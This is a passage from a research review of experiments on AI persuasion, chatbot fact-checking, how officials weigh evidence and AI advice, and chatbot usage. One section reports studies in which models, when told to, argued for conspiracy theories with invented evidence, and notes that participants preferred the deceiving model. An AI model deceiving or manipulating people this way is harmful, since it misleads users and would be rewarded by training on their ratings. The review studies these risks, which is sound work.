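| Ballot and colleagues, 2026 | 554 | Chat about the fire service | 7.9 (0.63) | Straight after the chat |
| Costello and colleagues, 2026, second experiment | 903 | Chat on an unrelated topic | 13.1 (0.88) | Straight after the chat |

The statistic *d* divides the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's ratings vary. Researchers often call 0.8 a large effect. Changes in points are easier to interpret than *d*, which slightly overstates the effects in these experiments because nobody with a rating below 50 could take part, so the starting ratings varied less. In another experiment in *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 10.9 points. The standard deviation was 15.6 beforehand and 24.6 afterwards,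 so the drop is 0.70 standard deviations by the first measure and 0.44 by the second.

Two further papers extend the method to new subjects. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applies it to conspiracy theories about events that are still developing. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) applies it to antisemitic theories, which are among the oldest.

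### What does the work in these conversations

An AI system might change minds because it has good evidence, because people think it is neutral, or because a patient conversation makes them feel heard. The other experiment in *Just the Facts*, with 1,290 believers, tested these explanations separately by changing one feature at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average drop in belief (points) |
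|---|---|
| Standard: the model argues with evidence | 10.9 |
| The model has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The model's answers are about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants know beforehand that the model will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The researchers present the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| The model must persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last version did clearly worse than the standard one. But the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points, which is more than half the standard effect, so length or a neutral manner could still matter somewhat.

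In the second experiment, one group read a single message that answered their stated reasons and then rated their belief again. The message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. This is encouraging for tools like Forethought's correction cards, but a card that every reader sees can't answer each reader's own reasons, so it may have less effect than the message did. Although all participants were paid, about 5% of those assigned to the conversation left before the final rating, compared with under 1% of those assigned to the message.

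Distrust of AI weakened the effect but did not remove it. Across three experiments with 2,594 people, each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale added about two points to the drop in belief. People whose trust was one standard deviation below average still lowered their belief by nearly 11 points more than the comparison group. The evidence is mixed on whether people respond better when they think the adviser is human. Boissin and colleagues told some participants that they were talking to an expert and found no difference. In the vaccine study, participants who believed they were talking to a person, such as a trainee journalist, lowered their belief nearly twice as much as those who knew it was AI. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have grown warier of chatbots, especially about health. But they excluded 87 participants who doubted that their partner was human, so the remaining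 participants may have been more trusting.

The conversations may also help careful reasoners most. In data from the 2024 study, people who scored one standard deviation higher on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to revise beliefs in light of evidence, lowered their belief by about 3.7 points more. The statistical support is weak, and participants answered the questions about open-minded thinking about 12 days after the conversation. Even people one standard deviation below average lowered their belief by 12 points, so the tool may help both less and more open-minded people.

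### Fact-checks that are sometimes wrong

A fact-based tool can handle conspiracy theories more easily than news, because most conspiracy theories are false while much news is true. In 2024, DeVerna and colleagues tested ChatGPT 3.5 as a fact-checker of 40 political headlines, half of them true, in an experiment with 2,159 Americans. Some participants saw the model's verdicts and others saw no AI advice. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the model correctly flagged 90% of the false headlines. It identified only 15% of the true ones as true, called 20% false and was unsure about the other 65%. If "unsure" counts as a mistake, it judged about 52% of all the headlines correctly, barely better than chance.

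DeVerna and colleagues concluded that such advice did not necessarily make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. The test's mix of true and false headlines also made the model look more accurate than it would on an ordinary news page. If nine headlines in ten were true, and the model still judged 15% of true headlines and 90% of false ones correctly, it would be right on only 22.5% of them (0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 90%).

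He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, gave 705 Americans a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 that could search the web as it answered. The researchers made one version left-leaning and another right-leaning by restricting each to particular news outlets and telling it which outlook to convey. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines, asked the chatbot at least one question about each, and rated them again.

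Users came to trust true headlines more and false ones less, even when the chatbot's politics clashed with their own. A clash reduced the gain only for true headlines that were also politically distant from the user. This is encouraging for tools meant to reach voters of every party, but trust also shifted when the chatbot was wrong or gave no clear answer.

A simple model shows why the error rate matters so much. Suppose each verdict moves a reader's trust by the same amount, *m*, in the direction of the verdict. If the checker is right with probability *p*, the average movement towards the truth is *m* × (2*p* − 1). This is 80% of *m* at 90% accuracy, half of *m* at 75%, and almost nothing at 52%. Below 50%, the tool moves readers away from the truth on average. Real readers probably discount some bad verdicts, but the results of He and colleagues suggest they don't discount them all.

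### The same skill in the service of falsehood

If facts change minds, invented facts might too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers instructed a model to argue for or against the theory. With a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points among people who heard the case for the theory and fell by 12.1 points among those who heard the case against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects.

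Participants preferred the misleading model. They rated its arguments stronger and its information newer, and their trust in AI rose slightly more after talking to it. This supports Forethought's worry about training a system on what people find helpful, since optimizing for these ratings would have rewarded the model that deceived them.

Telling ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments reduced its ability to promote the theories by more than half, but had little or no effect on its ability to argue against them. When it argued against the theories, belief fell by 11.0 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from the earlier 12.9. When it argued for them, belief rose by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 earlier. The increase was smaller partly because the model, limited to accurate claims, sometimes ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote.

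Some of the misleading effect remained because a model can choose true facts that suggest a false conclusion. Checking sentences one at a time, as in a note beneath a post, won't catch this. A tool that traces where a claim came from, or supplies the missing context, would have a better chance.

Developers' choices made a large difference in the last of the four experiments, in which the researchers told newer models to promote a theory and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theory by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. Claude also had the smallest share of claims rated false by fact-checking software, at 41%, compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini. GPT-5.2 mostly declined to mislead and often argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points.

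Participants then had a second conversation, in which they learned that the AI had misled them and a model rebutted its false claims. This more than reversed the damage, and in the first experiment belief ended 5.8 points lower than where it began. Outside a laboratory the deceiver won't arrange the correction, so this is best read as evidence that a reliable tool could undo the harm if people used it soon afterwards.

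### Persuading by sheer quantity

Political opinions raise a further difficulty because fact-checkers often can't say which side is right. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. Three of the experiments were on British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, argued about it by text with either an AI system or a human, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

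The AI systems shifted opinion by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people recruited online and 6.9 for professional canvassers. Champion debaters, who had chosen the topics and could win prizes of up to £1,000, shifted it by 8.3. After practising against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters reached 9.7, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

The gap between the AI and the coached debaters closed completely when the researchers made the AI write messages of about 50 words and wait about a minute and a half before each reply, as the debaters did. Under these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 without them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had examined the link between the number of claims and persuasion by randomly assigning different persuasive prompts and comparing the number of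 claims each produced with participants' final opinions.

In the 2026 experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between the thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders. The number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75%. Participants seemed unable to tell accurate claims from false ones. The share of false claims they heard was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). On this evidence, an honest AI system can persuade very well, but users won't punish a dishonest one, so the pressure to be accurate has to come from whoever builds or oversees it.

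The speed that makes AI persuasive may also make it a poor aid to judgement. Someone who receives nearly 300 words in under a second has little time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that people could end up "drowning in information", unable to work out what matters most. A reasoning tool for the public might do better to offer only a few strong points. Shortening the answers in *Just the Facts* did not measurably reduce their effect.

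Most of the change in political opinion did not last. When the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. In the 2024 conspiracy study the change held steady for two months, but nobody has shown that it would last for ten. Campaigns and newspapers also argue about policy all the time, which may erase the effect of a single conversation, while few people hear new arguments about the Kennedy assassination each week.

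### From a paid conversation to a vote

People who change their answer on a slider may not change what they do. The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues came closest to measuring behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with people who had discussed something else, those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more on average, and those who talked to a canvasser gave nearly 7 pence more. When the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect either effect, or any difference between the AI and canvasser groups.

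None of these experiments recorded how people voted. Donating a bonus is real behaviour, but it costs little and follows the conversation immediately. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier research in which AI's effects on people's opinions were unrelated to its effects on their actions, and in which information-dense conversations did less to produce real political action. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked participants to draft a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against the theories cut the share willing to post in favour of them by 24 percentage points, while arguments for the theories raised it by at most 9 points, even though private belief had moved about as far in both directions. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, which would help a public tool if the pattern held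 outside a mock post.

The experiments resemble voluntary use even less. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their conversations, which had a median length of 14 minutes, would be hard to reproduce with unpaid people. Participants had also chosen to join online surveys, and Ballot and colleagues recruited only people with some experience of chatbots. People who would refuse to discuss a cherished belief with a machine are largely missing from the results, and their beliefs may be the ones that most need correcting.

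Experiments on single conversations also don't measure the effects of years of use. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) warn of cognitive offloading, in which people leave their thinking to AI and may lose the ability to do it themselves. Someone could drop a false belief after every conversation and still become worse at spotting false beliefs without AI.

These results can narrow the estimate of one number in the formula, the shift among citizens. In the conspiracy experiments that compared treated and untreated groups, between 11% and 25% more people crossed from belief to disbelief after arguing with the AI. If that share shrank to a seventh over several months, as the average effect on political opinions did, about 1.5% to 3.5% would stay corrected. In the earlier illustration, a lasting 25% shift among citizens would raise the tie from 100,000 to 500,000, and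 a 1.5% shift would lower it to 30,000. How long corrections last therefore matters more to the comparison than the differences between most of these studies.

It is unclear whether these results carry over to AI risk, because none of the experiments tried to change or measure beliefs about it. The participants discussed conspiracy theories, headlines, British policies and a charity. There is a lot of evidence against conspiracy theories, and fact-checking software rated 91% of the theories in the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues false. There is no comparable evidence on whether AI systems will escape human control within a decade, so the 5-point drop for beliefs other than conspiracy theories, or the fading effects on policy opinions, may be a better guide to AI risk than the 2024 results.

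AI policy also differs from the topics of these experiments because the companies that supply the tools have a stake in the answer. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could skew a public debate by choosing which positions their models will argue for. Researchers could test this by having people ask chatbots from several laboratories whether the law should make those laboratories slow down, then measuring what the people believed afterwards.

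## Experiments on how officials and experts respond to evidence and AI advice

Officials who change their minds still have to get an organisation to act, so experiments on them need to track whether new beliefs lead to new policies. Researchers have done this mostly with mayors, councillors and civil servants, who are easier to recruit than ministers. Nearly all of these experiments used ordinary research findings rather than AI, but they are still relevant to AI reasoning tools because the same people would decide whether to act on a tool's advice.

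### Mayors who hear about research

Brazil has more than 5,000 mayors, who directly control local matters such as preschools and some taxes. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments with the help of the national confederation of municipalities.

In one experiment, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. They then learned the location and sample size of one randomly chosen evaluation of such a programme, and could bid for its results using lottery tickets for a free trip to the United States. The average bid was worth roughly $36. Officials who saw the results moved their estimates towards them, and moved further when the study was larger. On average, they showed no sign of favouring results that confirmed what they already thought, though about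 a quarter of the officials didn't change their estimates at all.

The other experiment tested whether giving officials evidence changed policy. Hjort and colleagues invited 881 mayors, chosen at random from 1,818 at a convention, to a 45-minute talk about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The talk described several trials in which the letters had worked. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality sent such letters. About 32% of the municipalities whose mayors were not invited did so, and attending the talk raised the probability by 10 percentage points.

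Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended. If the invitation worked only through the talk, it raised adoption by a little under 4 percentage points (0.379 × 10), which is a large effect for a single talk.

The letters are cheap and uncontroversial, however, and the invitation came from an organisation that the mayors trusted. Hjort and colleagues also concede that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. They can largely rule out that the talk simply made mayors keener to collect taxes, because it had no effect on the use of financial incentives for paying on time. Mayors who could not run for re-election were as likely to adopt the letters as those who could, which suggests that winning votes wasn't the main motive.

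Hjort and colleagues leave open why leaders hadn't already found this kind of information if they want it and act on it. A busy mayor may never think to look for trials of reminder letters, in which case a tool that only answers questions wouldn't have helped, but a presentation at the convention did.

### Good news and wide margins of error

A person can respond to evidence and still respond badly. The standard of comparison is Bayesian updating, the rule for combining an old belief with new evidence in proportion to how certain each is. In its simplest form,

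new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (result − old estimate)

where *k* is the variance of the old belief divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the new result. (Variance measures uncertainty.) Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school attendance by 3 points, with a variance of 4, and a study finds a rise of 5 points. If the study's variance is also 4, *k* is 0.5 and the official should now expect 4 points. If the study is much less precise, with a variance of 12, *k* is 0.25 and the official should expect only 3.5.

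In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested how closely people follow this rule. They recruited civil servants, aid-agency staff and researchers at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, where 162 of the 526 eligible attendees completed the survey. They recruited more participants at the two banks' headquarters. Participants estimated the probability of each of a range of possible effects for a programme, then estimated them again after seeing new results. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied both the result and its confidence interval (the range of plausible values).

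Participants paid too little attention to the width of the interval, so an imprecise study moved them nearly as far as a precise one. They also responded more to good news than to bad. Vivalt and Coville model this optimism by assuming that people react to a result *Y* as if it were *Y* plus some amount. Suppose that amount is 0.5 and *k* is 0.5, so that beliefs move halfway to the perceived result. An official who expected 3 points then moves up by 1.25 after a result of 5, but down by only 0.75 after a result of 1, so two studies that should cancel out leave the official more hopeful. In the experiment, the two biases together could lead people to expect an effect almost 10% larger than a Bayesian with the same starting belief would. Their range of uncertainty was also 31% narrower than it should have been.

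The policymakers started out more optimistic and more confident than the researchers, although they knew less about the programmes. But the three groups did not differ significantly in how they handled new evidence. The researchers' lower expectations probably came from what they had already read rather than from special skill in weighing a new result. This weakens the hope that experts will correct an AI tool's mistakes for the leaders who rely on them. It is also a reason to offer the experts better tools, since Vivalt and Coville point out that senior policymakers often have no time to read research and depend on briefings from people like the study's participants.

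The way evidence was presented affected the biases. People came closer to the Bayesian rule when they saw sample sizes instead of equivalent confidence intervals, and more detail about the spread of likely results also made them more responsive. Vivalt and Coville list other methods that have had some success, including decision aids, group deliberation and training in statistics. A forecasting tool that shows "30%, with a wide margin of error" may therefore mislead a minister even if it states the uncertainty correctly. "Only four similar cases, with different results" might work better, though nobody has tested that wording.

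### Evidence a politician would rather not see

Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, studied how 954 Danish city councillors responded to evidence on whether public or private suppliers provide better local services. Danish parties have argued over this question for decades, so the evidence could threaten the councillors' political views.

Some councillors saw an invented table in which 107 parents were satisfied with one school and 32 were not, while 47 were satisfied with another and 9 were not. The larger school has more satisfied parents, but the smaller one has a higher satisfaction rate, 84% against 77%. When the schools were labelled School A and School B, about three-quarters of the councillors picked the right one. When one was labelled public and the other private, their answers depended on their politics. In this experiment and a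 similar one on road maintenance, councillors whose views best fitted the figures had an 84% to 98% chance of answering correctly, compared with 38% to 61% for those whose views fitted worst.

More evidence didn't fix this in a third experiment, which gave councillors one, three or five sets of figures on patients' recovery after injuries. All the sets favoured the same provider by about the same margin. The table below gives each group's chance of a correct answer when the private provider did better, calculated from Baekgaard and colleagues' published coefficients.

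| Councillors | One set of figures | Five sets of figures |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest supporters of private provision | 77% | 92% |
| Strongest supporters of public provision | 50% | 42% |

The extra figures helped the councillors who liked the conclusion and, if anything, hurt the rest, so the gap between the two groups grew from under 30 points to 50. That finding is tentative, because the extra figures made no statistically clear difference when the public provider did better. Danish citizens who took the same tests were similarly biased.

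In a related experiment with 889 Danish councillors, the researchers told some of them beforehand that they would have to defend their answers in an argument suitable for someone who disagreed. This requirement widened the gap between the councillors whom the figures suited best and those whom they suited worst from 35 points to 54. Among ordinary citizens, it narrowed the gap from 51 points to 34, though the statistical support for that is weaker. Only experienced politicians became more biased. Those who had first won office the year before showed no change, which fits the idea that politicians learn on the job to respond to a request for reasons by defending their position.

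This matters for the coaching tools that Forethought calls reflection scaffolding. Prompting voters to explain a view may help them see its weaknesses, but the same prompt might help a long-serving minister build a better case for a bad plan. However, the politicians in the experiment were preparing to persuade an opponent, and privately asking them what would change their minds might have a different effect.

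Outside scrutiny has worked better in at least one case. When researchers sent letters to US state legislators warning that false statements could damage their reputations and cost them votes, fact-checkers were less likely to rate those legislators' later statements as false. This supports Forethought's expectation that public fact-checking tools would work partly by making speakers more careful.

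### Telling legislators what voters think

Politicians might be more open to information about their own voters, since their jobs depend on those voters. Butler and Nickerson tested this in New Mexico in the summer of 2008, during a special legislative session on spending proposals. They surveyed 10,690 residents and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion.

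If legislators who got the results shared them with colleagues, the comparison would understate the effect. A re-analysis that allowed for this put the effect at nearly twice the original size, but Coppock (2016), in *Information Spillovers*, reported that a coding error had made those results incorrect. The original finding does not depend on the re-analysis. It is still unclear how far such information spreads within a legislature, which matters if a tool given to a few members is meant to influence the rest.

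A later, larger attempt to inform legislators about public opinion failed. *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (Kalla and Porter, 2021) reports two field experiments that offered 2,346 sitting US legislators a dashboard of accurate data on their constituents' opinions. In one experiment 11% looked at it, and in the other 2.3% did. Looking at it did not make their perceptions of public opinion more accurate.

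The difference may be due to how the legislators got the information. The New Mexico legislators received a finding about their own district shortly before a vote, whereas Kalla and Porter's legislators had to open a dashboard and explore it with no particular decision in mind. Many AI reasoning tools resemble the dashboard. If this explanation is right, a safety researcher who wants a senator to see a forecast should tie it to a bill the senator will vote on next week instead of sending a link to a forecasting site.

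Correcting a fact doesn't always change the opinion that seems to rest on it. According to the Niskanen Center, Adam Thal found that politicians overestimate how many of their constituents struggle financially, and that correcting them does not change their opinions. However, *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators’ support for undemocratic practices* (Druckman, Kang and colleagues, 2023) reports that legislators became less supportive of such practices after learning that they had misjudged the other party. A legislator who backs undemocratic practices out of fear of the other side loses that reason when the fear proves exaggerated. Thal's politicians may have had other reasons for their opinions on spending.

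### Findings that fit an existing routine

City governments sometimes ignore evidence they gathered themselves. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments test small changes in how they communicate. One trial compared a city's usual letter about unpaid traffic fines with a simpler one. Conditions for using the results were nearly ideal, because the new wording was cheap, city staff had helped to write it, and lawyers had already approved it.

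The cities adopted the new wording in 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence made little difference. They adopted 30% of the versions that had clearly worked and 25% of those that had done worse than the old approach. Adoption rose with the size of the effect, from 17% in the bottom third of trials to 38% in the top third, but this increase could be due to chance.

The best predictor was whether the city had been sending something similar before the trial.

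| Before the trial | Trials | New wording adopted |
|---|---|---|
| The city already sent a similar message | 21 | 14 (67%) |
| The city sent nothing similar | 52 | 6 (12%) |

Where a letter already went out every month, staff only had to change the text. Where the trial had created a new letter, someone had to find the staff and time to keep sending it, and usually nobody did. DellaVigna and colleagues call this organisational inertia. The gap in adoption was the same when they compared trials within a single city, which suggests it did not arise because cities with existing messages were better run. It was also much the same for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send.

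Forgetting didn't explain the low adoption either, since 14 of the 15 staff members who recalled the results years later recalled them correctly. When asked what would help them most to adopt successful changes, city employees put priority from decision-makers among the top answers, above money and training. Stronger evidence and simple reminders came last. Because so many good results went unused, the trials delivered about a third of the improvement they could have.

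Academics and staff of behavioural units predicted the overall adoption rate fairly well, at 32%, but they expected adoption to be only 11 percentage points higher for existing messages than for new ones. The actual gap was 55 points. People who spend their careers on evidence-based policy misjudged what stops governments from using evidence, so builders of AI tools with less experience of government will probably misjudge it too.

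DellaVigna and colleagues also reanalyzed the Brazilian data and found a larger persuasive effect in municipalities that already sent reminders, though they note that another model could explain the pattern. For AI tools, the lesson would be to improve a step that already exists. A laboratory that reviews safety before each release could easily add a forecast to the review document. A laboratory without a review would have to create one first, even with a better forecast.

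Hjort and colleagues found that beliefs changed among the tax officials who worked under the mayors as well as among the mayors, so a leader's new belief can spread to their staff. This also gives some support to aiming AI reasoning tools at the top of an organisation. Another reason is that the head of a department can make people act on an excellent AI briefing about a neglected danger, while an analyst who reads it can't necessarily do so.

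### Too much trust in AI, or trust in the wrong places

None of these experiments gave an official an AI adviser, and there is much less direct evidence on how officials respond to one. The usual worry is automation bias, the tendency to trust and follow whatever a computer produces. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”?*, argue that it could affect decisions about whether to go to war. They think leaders may mistake a statistical output for a considered judgement because chatbots imitate human reasoning so well, and may also feel less responsible for what follows. They report no experiment of their own.

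Evidence from other professions makes it credible that officials will defer too readily to AI. In aviation, medicine and military operations, people using automated advice have accepted false alarms, overlooked contradictory signs and failed to check the advice against other sources. Stress and lack of time make this worse. People with little experience of AI, however, tend to distrust it, while those with moderate experience often rely on it too heavily. In a 2024 wargame about a crisis over Taiwan, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, leaders put off decisions while they examined the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations. Whether they were wrong to delay depends on how good the recommendations were and how much time the players had, and one game can't settle the question.

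The experiments on evidence point to a subtler failure, in which people follow advice that fits what they already think or hope and ignore the rest. Researchers call this selective adherence. A simple model with invented numbers shows how much damage it can do. Suppose a laboratory executive, relying on instinct, correctly recognises 60% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones. An AI adviser gets 80% of each right, and its mistakes are independent of the executive's. The executive acts on their shared judgement when they agree, and sometimes defers to the adviser when they disagree.

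| How often the executive gives way | Dangerous models recognised | Safe models recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | 60% |
| Always | 80% | 80% |
| Half the time | 70% | 70% |
| 90% when the adviser is reassuring, 30% when it is alarming | 59% | 85% |

The last row is based on an exaggerated form of the optimism that Vivalt and Coville measured. If half the models are dangerous, the executive's overall accuracy rises from 60% to 72%, which would give them good reason to think the adviser was helping. But they recognise slightly fewer of the dangerous models than they did alone, because they give more weight to the adviser's wrong reassurances than to its correct alarms. To recognise as many as they did alone, they would have to accept at least 34% of the unexpected alarms. An executive with severe automation bias, who always followed the adviser, would have a success rate of at least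 80% in this example, which is better than that of one who listens selectively.

That conclusion depends on the adviser being better than the executive. If the adviser is right only half the time, always following it is worse than ignoring it. Few people could tell which kind of adviser they had on a question like whether a new model will evade human control, because, as Dai says, it takes years to learn the answers.

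An experiment could distinguish the use of good AI advice from blind deference by planting mistakes. Researchers would give officials past decisions with known outcomes, let a random half of the officials consult an AI adviser, and make the adviser wrong in randomly chosen cases. The share of planted mistakes that officials accepted would measure automation bias. The difference between how often they accepted welcome and unwelcome advice of equal quality would measure selective adherence.

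The same design would suit AI safety researchers. There appears to be no published controlled study of whether AI assistance improves their judgement, as distinct from the amount of code or text they produce. A researcher with a fast assistant might run three times as many tests and still misread the results. Experimenters could give researchers reports of safety tests, some with a serious hidden flaw, and record whether they notice it with and without AI help.

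### Where officials get stuck

On the evidence so far, officials change their beliefs about as readily as other people do. Brazilian mayors updated their beliefs in response to research much as one would hope, and political attitudes swayed Danish councillors' reading of figures about as strongly as they swayed Danish citizens'. Officials and the public differ mostly in what happens before evidence reaches them and after it changes their minds.

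The first obstacle is getting officials to look at the evidence. The experiments with ordinary people hide this problem because they paid participants, and no one pays legislators enough to get them to look at a dashboard. Once officials have seen the evidence, the obstacles are incentives and organisation. While a citizen who stops believing a conspiracy theory has nothing further to do, a mayor has to see that a letter goes out, and an experienced politician may have a public position to protect.

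These experiments give a rough idea of how many leaders a tool might influence. In the earlier illustration, a tool corrected one of 200 leaders for every 100,000 citizens. The next table keeps the figure for citizens but bases the figure for leaders on these experiments. It counts adopting a policy after a talk as correcting a mistake. This may overstate the number of leaders corrected, since some of the mayors may have had no mistake to correct.

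| Assumption about the 200 leaders | Leaders moved | Influence a leader needs, relative to a citizen, for a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Attend like the Brazilian mayors (37.9%), and 10% of them act | 7.6 | 13,000 |
| Open the tool like Kalla and Porter's legislators (11%), and 10% of them act | 2.2 | 45,000 |
| Open it like their second group (2.3%), and 10% of them act | 0.46 | 217,000 |
| Attend like the mayors, but action needs a new routine | 1.3 | 76,000 |

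The last row reduces the 10% in proportion to the gap between 67% and 12% that DellaVigna and colleagues found. This reduction is probably too large, since some of the Brazilian municipalities also had to start from nothing.

In this table, an invitation from a trusted organisation and an unsolicited link differ by a factor of about 16, and no plausible improvement in the advice would make up that difference. But the mayors' 10% is for a cheap policy that nobody opposed. Delaying a release while a rival catches up is expensive, and no experiment has tested whether better evidence persuades a laboratory's leaders to do it.

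## Who uses these tools now, and for what

Surveys and usage records are the best evidence on reach and uptake because they reflect the tools and questions people choose for themselves, whereas in the experiments researchers chose both. They cover the general public much better than decision-makers, and they mostly concern general chatbots such as ChatGPT, not the specialised tools that Forethought sketches.

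### What the public asks chatbots

OpenAI says 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week and more than 100 million pay for a subscription, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). The Polish broadcaster TVN24 reports in *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* that Google's Gemini app has a billion users a month and Meta AI more than a billion, but warns that monthly and weekly counts aren't comparable. Anyone who uses two chatbots would also count twice in a combined total.

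In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 49% of American adults said they use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% said they use them daily. Many fewer use them on public questions. Weeks before the midterm elections, 8% were using chatbots to find information about them, according to Pew's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). Of that 8%, 71% had checked the accuracy of something they had heard about the candidates or issues, and 40% had asked for suggestions on how to vote.

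Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose internationally from 7% to 10% in a year, and that a third of those users ask a chatbot to judge whether a source is reliable. Press Gazette notes no such rise in the United Kingdom or the United States. The table combines these figures, and its 6% and 3% are the share of users multiplied by the share of those users with that purpose.

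| What people use a chatbot for | Share | Who and when |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | 49% | US adults, February 2026 |
| Searching for information | 42% | US adults, February 2026 |
| Medical advice | 20% | US adults, February 2026 |
| News | 13% | US adults, February 2026 |
| News, at least weekly | 10% | International survey, 2026 |
| Information about the midterm elections | 8% | US adults, October 2026 |
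| Checking claims about those elections | 6% | US adults, October 2026 |
| Judging whether a news source is reliable | 3% | International survey, 2026 |
| First place to look for breaking news | 1% | US adults, December 2025 |

The last figure comes from another Pew poll, which Mediaite's *Overhyped?* describes. In that poll, 28% of people turned first to a search engine, where they may see an AI summary without asking for one. Surveys about chatbots therefore miss some of the public's exposure to AI answers.

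The people who use chatbots for news are mostly people who already follow it closely. Weekly use is 18% among the most intensive news consumers and 7% among those who look at the news once a day. It is also higher at the political extremes, at 16% on the far left and 15% on the far right. For now, a tool open to everyone will probably reach keen and partisan news readers first, and it may do little to help the least informed people.

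Chatbot users also trust these tools more than other people do. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of everyone else. Among Americans who don't use chatbots at all, 76% give doubts about accuracy as at least a minor reason, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans followed the 2026 midterm results*. Perhaps trying a chatbot reassures people, in which case a good first experience could win over many sceptics. Or perhaps only trusting people try one, and the remaining half of the population will be much harder to reach. A one-time survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

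*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) analysed 4.3 million chatbot conversations from three public collections, dating from 2023 to 2025. Politics, defined broadly enough to include help with a government form, appeared in 3.3% and 3.9% of conversations in the two larger collections and in 18.7% of those that users had chosen to share by link. In about 65% of political messages, users asked for information or an explanation, while in 9% they expressed an opinion or argued a case. Asking for information is closer to what reasoning tools are for than debating is.

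Longer conversations were more often political, and Zu takes this as a sign that people bring politics to chatbots when they are working through a problem. The evidence for that is weak, because the analysis counts a conversation as political if any one message is, so longer conversations have more chances to qualify. In the largest collection, 2.6% of single-message conversations were political, compared with 12.4% of those with eleven or more messages. If every message had an independent 2.6% chance of being political, 25% of eleven-message conversations would qualify.

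### Asking Grok whether a post is true

On X, a user who doubts a post can tag Grok, xAI's chatbot, and ask whether the post is true. Grok usually answers within seconds in a public reply. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, found 47,899 such requests in a 10% sample from January and February 2026, which implies about 480,000 in two months, or roughly 8,000 a day. The real number is higher because the sample included only requests with one of a few set phrases, such as "is this true". But an AI model classed about a quarter of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no question, since some people tag Grok to mock whoever wrote the post.

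Even Grok is used for fact-checking only a minority of the time. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025, and users asked Grok to verify something in 17.8% of them. About 77% of the users appeared only once, but this probably overstates how many people tried Grok and gave up, because someone who used it ten times could easily appear once in a random sample.

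Bobek and colleagues also found that Grok's answers typically reach small audiences, which weakens the argument that public tools create common knowledge. If a legislator asks Grok about a laboratory's safety claim, her colleagues could see the answer, but most won't, and she has no reason to think they have. A correction beneath the original post would come much closer to the shared knowledge that Hadshar and Forethought hope for.

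The quality of the answers is hard to judge. Wack and Warren describe a study by Renault and colleagues in which an earlier version of Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9% of 188 posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another on 59.3%. Grok may have been nearly as good as the professionals, or the posts may have been too ambiguous for anyone to settle. Readers often can't check the answers themselves. In the 2026 sample, Grok named a source or gave a link in 30% of its answers and referred vaguely to reports or searches in 60%.

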